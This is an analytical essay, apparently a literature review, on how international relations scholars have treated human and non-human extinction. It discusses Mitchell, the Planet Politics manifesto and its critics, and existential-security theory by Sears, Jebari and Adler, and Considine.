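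Hanson is right to reject the charge of enslavement, because in the passage Mitchell and Chaudhury quote, he doesn't propose forcing anyone into a refuge. But he doesn't mention pay or consent there either, and the word he uses for putting people in the refuge, "stock", is normally used for supplies. In his plan, hunter-gatherers are useful mainly because they could start humanity's return to industry. If "whiteness" means a way of life rather than a skin colour, this also suggests an answer to his question, because the plan uses one people's skills to restore another people's society. Mitchell and Chaudhury could have made that criticism without the accusation of slavery.

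### A people loses its valley

Suppose a government turns a valley into a strict nature reserve. It moves out the 5,000 people whose families have hunted and fished there for a thousand years, and gives them money and houses in a distant town. Nobody dies, and the elk and salmon do well. Two generations later, no one remembers how to live in the valley or speaks the language its people used to name everything in it.

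By the standards of existential-risk research, this hardly matters. It affects fewer than one person in a million and leaves humanity's long-term potential much as it was. Woods and Schuster criticise this way of thinking in *Calamity Theory*, partly because, in The Good Robot's summary, it assumes genocides matter less than mass extinctions. In the book's chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they argue that reducing existential risk makes sense "only in confronting concrete situations of suffering", including colonialism and racism. "Only" is too strong, because looking for dangerous asteroids is worth doing even though it relieves no present suffering. But anyone who ranks disasters purely by the number of future lives at stake will put every genocide in history near the bottom.

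The reserve is a success by the conservationist's figures. Many conservationists would oppose the eviction as unjust, but it would not make their species counts look any worse. Mitchell's criticism applies to a real proposal, made by the biologist E. O. Wilson in *Half-Earth* (2016), to set aside half the planet for nature. Duffy says the same logic underlies parts of the international commitment to protect 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030. She reports that Mitchell criticises Wilson's idea for presenting Indigenous peoples and other communities of colour as hostile or indifferent to the environment, and that other critics fear it could lead to large-scale removals.

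Someone who thinks in terms of worlds would say that a world has ended, even though every member of every species is alive. Mitchell makes a similar point about a real case, the destruction of *qimmit*, the sled dogs of the Inuit. Dogs as a species were never in danger, but as Duffy reports the argument, the killings destroyed the kinship between Inuit and their dogs and the way of life that went with it. International definitions of genocide and ecocide do not capture that loss.

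This is the case that (bio)plurality handles best, but it also raises a problem. A ranching family whose great-grandparents settled on taken land has its own web of relations with the land and the cattle. Returning the land might end that web, which could also be distinct and irreplaceable. Neither Duffy nor Fibisan reports a test for choosing between the two. Woods and Schuster, who also put relations at the centre of ethics, quote María Puig de la Bellacasa's warning that care "can do good; it can oppress", so a relation isn't worth keeping just because it exists.

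Theriault and Mitchell suggest a partial answer when they ask for respect for "refusals of subjugation and erasure". On that view, it matters whether someone forced a web of relations on those inside it, or forced them out. The ranchers' claim would then be weaker than that of the people their ancestors displaced. The wishes of the evicted people's grandchildren would also matter, since some may prefer the town.

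### Successors replace humans

Suppose that over 500 years parents choose more and more changes to their children's bodies, until most people are digital. Nobody forces anyone, and the last unmodified human dies in bed at 104.

To a transhumanist, this could be the best outcome available. Cremer and Kemp list modified humans, cyborgs, androids and digital beings among the successors whose lives transhumanists expect to be more valuable than present ones. Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out this kind of change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". It could also allow far more lives. In estimates that Cremer and Kemp cite, a humanity that stays on Earth might have 10<sup>16</sup> future members, while widespread settlement of space could allow 10<sup>58</sup> happy simulated lives. Cremer and Kemp respond that this is a different subject from the survival of *Homo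 sapiens*, and that it is not obviously a matter of existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp see the same problem in policy on artificial intelligence. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years, but he recommends research into making general AI safe over delaying it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp argue that some people would accept that risk and others would not, and they ask who gets to choose.

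If digital people replaced humans, a conservationist would count *Homo sapiens* as extinct, however happy its successors were. Other species might do better or worse, because digital people wouldn't need farmland but might cover it with solar panels.

Mitchell's position on artificial successors to humanity is hard to work out. Her 2017 remarks on welcoming post-human beings don't mention artificial intelligence, so they don't commit her to welcoming it. By 2020 she was asking whose future writers have in mind when they speak of humanity's future. That question applies to successors too, and it gives her reason to distrust beings she might have welcomed in 2017. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey of its members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, with a median age in the early thirties. If people like these designed the successors, one group's idea of a good life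 could replace every other human world, even if nobody used force.

Woodard reports a related criticism from Zakiyyah Iman Jackson, who writes about race and the idea of the human. Jackson argues that placing humans and animals on a continuum does nothing to remove racial hierarchy, because people can still rank some humans as closer to animals than others. Woodard adds that much current theory against human-centredness offers little beyond self-sacrifice for future species. Moynihan takes the opposite view, that humans share a vocation to build a future for life. Woodard doesn't dismiss this, but calls working out who the "we" would be "a gigantic task". Woods and Schuster see no obligation to put transhuman ambitions ahead of the relations people already have, and would rather improve how people live and die together.

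## How have scholars of international relations dealt with extinction since?

In 2016, when Mitchell found IR nearly silent about extinction, the journal *Millennium* ran two articles back to back that made much the same complaint. They were Cameron Harrington's *The Ends of the World*, whose draft is dated 2017, and the *Planet Politics* manifesto by Burke and colleagues, including Mitchell.

Harrington called extinction "undertheorized" in a discipline that developed under the threat of nuclear annihilation, but he thought IR scholars already had some useful tools. In the 1980s there was a lively debate about nuclear winter, and peace researchers had begun to study the security of individuals and of the whole globe. The Copenhagen School, a group of security theorists, later studied how leaders present something as an existential threat to justify emergency measures. Harrington suggested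 returning to this work with extinction in mind. He also cited Nick Bostrom on existential risk, so at least one IR scholar besides Mitchell was reading both of the literatures she brought together.

He saw two difficulties for governments. Extinction is many processes running at different speeds, so they have no single threat to act against, and they struggle to plan a century ahead, let alone a millennium. His example of an institution that does plan that far ahead is the Svalbard seed vault, which opened in the Norwegian Arctic in 2008. In 2015, a Syrian seed bank asked for 130 of its 325 boxes back because of the civil war. The vault mostly protects crops, though, so it is more a safeguard for the human food supply than a defence against extinction in Mitchell's sense.

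### The manifesto and its critics

Burke and colleagues argue that diplomacy between states is failing the planet, and they propose new laws and institutions. A Coal Convention would ban the mining and burning of coal, much as existing treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. International law would recognise "crimes against biodiversity", and might treat a pod of dolphins as it now treats a nation or an ethnic group. An Earth System Council, modelled on the UN Security Council, would decide by majority vote and have seats for scientists, major ecosystems and groups of species as well as states. The Amazon basin might get the status of a nation in the UN General Assembly.

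Mitchell's article separated extinction from death. In their section on mass extinction, they also separate mass extinction from the extinction of single species. They argue that mass extinction is more than the sum of lost species, because it threatens the conditions that let life continue at all.

In the same section, Burke and colleagues badly misreport a finding by the conservation group WWF. They write that WWF found 52 per cent of species had gone extinct between 1970 and 2010, but WWF had reported an average fall of 52 per cent in the vertebrate populations it tracked. The mistake confuses population decline with extinction, even though they insist that extinction is more than a large number of deaths. Elsewhere in the manifesto they give a far smaller figure, 617 vertebrate species extinct in the wild since 1500.

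The proposed crime also does not fit easily with Mitchell's theory, because it follows the same model as "omnicide". It would cover the death or endangerment of "large numbers of animals or whole species", which its proposers compare to genocide. This may be the only practical way to write such a law, since prosecutors need perpetrators and victims.

Chandler, Cudworth and Hobden (2018), in *Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Liberal Cosmopolitan IR*, agreed that IR scholars were badly equipped for the ecological crisis. But they thought the manifesto revived the liberal internationalism of the 1990s, when many people hoped that global institutions would enforce justice on behalf of humanity. They thought the wars in Iraq and Libya had discredited that hope. They also objected that the manifesto's proposals treated symptoms and relied on coercive law from above and on grand abstractions such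 as "global ethics".

Chandler and colleagues raise strong practical objections. Governments have controlled certain drugs for decades, yet the illegal drug trade is still one of the largest markets in the world. An Earth System Council could hardly coerce the most powerful states, so enforcement would fall on the weaker ones. They also ask why a treaty should cover coal but not oil, or meat and dairy farming.

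Chandler and colleagues also object to the manifesto's line "We need not focus on who is responsible", which is hard to defend. By 2020 Mitchell was asking who causes extinction and who suffers from it. But they are wrong to say that the manifesto leaves out global inequality. It describes a world "fractured by inequalities" and states that "we do not have a coal problem, we have a capitalism problem".

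Chandler and colleagues offer a "Non-Manifesto for the Capitalocene", using the term "Capitalocene" to blame capitalism, rather than humanity as a whole, for the state of the planet. They reject all global emergency measures and look for change from below. They see no end to the crisis under capitalism, though they admit that communist Russia and China also exploited people and damaged the environment.

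They even use Mitchell's favourite distinction, between the ontic and the ontological, against her. They argue that globalisation changed IR only at the ontic level, by adding companies and campaign groups to the list of actors. The ecological crisis changes it at the ontological level, because governments can no longer treat nature as something separate that they can manage. On this view, the manifesto is a last attempt to save IR. The argument is clever, but people trying to save a species that has twenty years left can't wait for capitalism to end.

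Levine, Fishel and colleagues (2017) replied in the same issue of *Millennium*, rejecting the charge of a hidden "liberal-imperialist agenda" and denying that they claimed a God's-eye view of the planet. They say that the manifesto combined governance with resistance, and that reforming international environmental law is still "one important line of change". They are right about resistance, since the manifesto calls for "subversion" as well as regulation. But combining the two doesn't settle who would enforce the Council's decisions, or against whom.

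Burke and Fishel have since developed the Council in a book, *The Ecology Politic*. A reviewer in *Critical Inquiry* thought their vision at times "risks abstraction" in its institutional blueprints, but admired their refusal to water them down.

Extinction itself hardly comes up in this dispute. Chandler and colleagues' main complaint about the section on mass extinction is that it leaves out what the new global ethics would contain.

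### Scholars who build on Mitchell

Youatt (2017), in *Anthropocentrism and the Politics of the Living*, takes up Mitchell's point that there is an "enormous blind spot" about biodiversity loss, and that the way scholars produce knowledge sustains it. Biologists haven't finished counting species, and social scientists haven't thought much about what the losses mean for politics. Youatt adds that people have hardly ignored other species, since colonial collectors catalogued them and modern agriculture depends on knowing some of them in great detail. But IR scholars tend to miss the part that other species already play in politics.

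Youatt's main example is the border between Texas and Mexico. The ocelot, a wild cat, is endangered on the American side but does much better in Central and South America. Cars are the main cause of ocelot deaths near the border. The nilgai, an antelope brought from India to Texas in the 1930s for hunting, now wanders across a quarantine line that keeps out ticks carrying cattle fever. That line runs parallel to the barriers against migrants, and words such as "invasive" and "endangered" are applied to both animals and people in the area. The example gives a good idea of what IR would look like if it included other species. But Youatt mostly asks who counts as a political actor, which is a different question from what is lost when a species such as the ocelot goes extinct.

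Simangan makes more direct use of Mitchell's account of extinction. From the theologian Paul Tillich she takes three kinds of anxiety, about death, meaninglessness and guilt, and finds all of them in what IR scholars write about the Anthropocene. Her argument about death goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can be certain about the future, and this makes people anxious.
2. To escape the anxiety, they turn it into fear of some outside object that they can fight, as governments do when they declare a security threat.
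3. In the Anthropocene humans are themselves the source of the danger, so there is no outside object to fight.
4. Treating extinction as a security threat therefore tends to protect the arrangements that caused it.

She concludes that IR scholars should accept uncertainty and welcome "future life forms" and other worlds, which could be less human-centred, less Western and less oppressive.

The argument works well against some proposed solutions, such as engineering the climate, where poorer countries have had little say, but less well for human extinction. Simangan writes that the present extinction might end this world for humanity but is "also the beginning of other worlds". She also hopes that "the Anthropos of the future", meaning future humanity, will be less colonial and exploitative, but if humanity is extinct, there will be no future humanity. She seems to switch between discussing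 the end of a species and the end of a bad way of running the world, though people could welcome the second without welcoming the first.

Simangan does warn of a related danger near the end of the article. She says existentialist thinking can "fall prey to fatalism" when people refuse to look for anything better than business as usual. She adds that it can also hide the fact that some people are more responsible than others. Both warnings also apply to Mitchell's ethics of gratitude.

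Like Mitchell and Chaudhury, Simangan places hope in the futures that Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour are creating. Chipato and Chandler's concern that such alternatives may not escape modern patterns of governance also applies to her argument, and a case she mentions supports it. In 2020 the UN Development Programme was already recommending a form of planetary stewardship that includes peoples who see humans and nature as entangled. An international agency can evidently adopt that worldview and still try to manage the planet. This is no reason to ignore what those peoples want, but their ideas alone may not change who makes the decisions.

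### Keeping survival, but changing whose survival it is

Other scholars agree that IR has a problem with extinction but draw nearly the opposite conclusion to Mitchell's. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposes a security policy that protects humankind, instead of the state, from human-made dangers that could end civilisation or the species. States and global institutions would provide this protection through mutual restraint and resilience, taking later generations into account. Sears adds that thinking in terms of national security could make these dangers worse. In an arms race, for example, each government arms to protect its own people and adds to the danger for everyone.

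*International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, also by Sears, sets out the theory behind this. His premise is that the means of destruction available at a given time determine which forms of protection can work. War, the balance of power and sovereign states protect poorly against a threat that could destroy everyone. Nations now depend on one another to survive, so he concludes that security is better understood as the survival of humanity.

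Sears could tell Mitchell that IR scholars were right to care about survival but wrong about whose survival mattered most. He could add that gratitude won't dismantle nuclear warheads. That is a good answer as far as weapons are concerned. Mitchell could reply that he draws the same boundary around humanity that she objects to, one that excludes every other species. Lewis-Jones, who applies the framework to nuclear weapons, describes humanity as "a single group worthy of collective survival". Mitchell and Theriault also distrust this kind of undivided "humanity".

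Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk. But in their subtitle they ask whether existential security means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Chandler, Cudworth and Hobden had raised a similar worry about the manifesto. The worry is fair whether the new authority is meant to protect people or other species.

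Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, use IR theory to try to explain why existential risk would eventually fall and stay low, as many writers on the subject assume it will. Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk never fell, the chance of such a catastrophe within ten centuries would be 1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 84 per cent. Humanity would then probably not last long whatever anyone did now, and preventing one disaster would save far fewer future lives than Bostrom's estimates suggest.

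Their answer is a world system of governance, meaning institutions with enough authority to settle disputes, make war between states unlikely and help governments cooperate. It could be a world state or a looser union. It would also end the arms races that lead governments to neglect safety. The Soviet bioweapons programme, for instance, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979.

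Jebari and Adler find reasons to expect such a system in theories of IR that usually disagree. Some realists thought that nuclear weapons, which would let a small state destroy a large one, gave every state a reason to accept a common authority. Daniel Deudney prefers a federal arrangement in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use the weapons, so that no single government controls them. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, starts from the desire of people and states to be recognized as equals, which he thinks only a world state can guarantee as a right. He guesses that one will emerge within about 200 years.

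At Ord's rate, the chance of a catastrophe in those 200 years is about 31 per cent, and Jebari and Adler predict a world system only if humanity lasts long enough to build it. Many other realists expect anarchy to continue. Jebari and Adler's argument still challenges Mitchell's claim that IR has no framework for extinction, because it suggests that scholars had relevant theories all along and needed only to apply them. But it challenges her claim only about human extinction. Their table of risks includes nuclear war, severe warming, artificial intelligence, bioweapons, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and pandemics, but not the loss of other species, even as a danger to people.

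### Can survival be a neutral goal?

Considine doubts that any version of survival can be the starting point Sears needs. Nuclear-armed states appeal to survival to justify their weapons. The United States and France reserve them for defending "vital interests", and Britain speaks of its "way of life". In 1996 the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when "the very survival of a State" was at stake.

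Considine thinks supporters of nuclear deterrence and disarmament are trapped in repeating the same argument because both appeal to survival. Supporters of deterrence believe that nuclear weapons keep people alive, while supporters of disarmament want people to survive in spite of them. In her view, nobody can now separate survival from annihilation, so scholars should question survival itself before they argue about how to achieve it.

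If Considine is right, putting humanity in the place of the state solves less than Sears hopes, because a government could also threaten annihilation in humanity's name. But she is more convincing about how governments talk than about what is possible. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and a world with a few dozen warheads would be much less able to destroy itself than today's, whatever its leaders meant by survival. Her article is close to the examination of survival that Mitchell wanted, although it covers only the survival of people and states.

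### How far has the gap closed?

The gap has closed quite a lot for human extinction. IR scholars now have a named framework, published criticism of it and an application to nuclear weapons. The charge of neglect was never entirely fair to IR's work on human extinction, given what Morgenthau, Herz and the early advocates of world government had written. But the field is small. In 2025 Lewis-Jones still called existential security "an emergent security studies framework", and some of the work comes from outside IR departments. Jebari and Adler published theirs through the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, and Hobson was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

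IR scholarship still has a wide gap on the extinction of other life. IR scholars write more about the Anthropocene than they did, and Simangan cites a 2020 review of 52 journal articles on it, but articles about the Anthropocene don't necessarily say much about extinction. Harrington and the manifesto both discuss species loss alongside warming and acidifying oceans, as part of a general crisis, and the manifesto's most detailed proposal is about coal. A student who wants to know what world politics loses when a species disappears can start with Mitchell, Youatt and Simangan, but will soon have to turn to biologists and philosophers.
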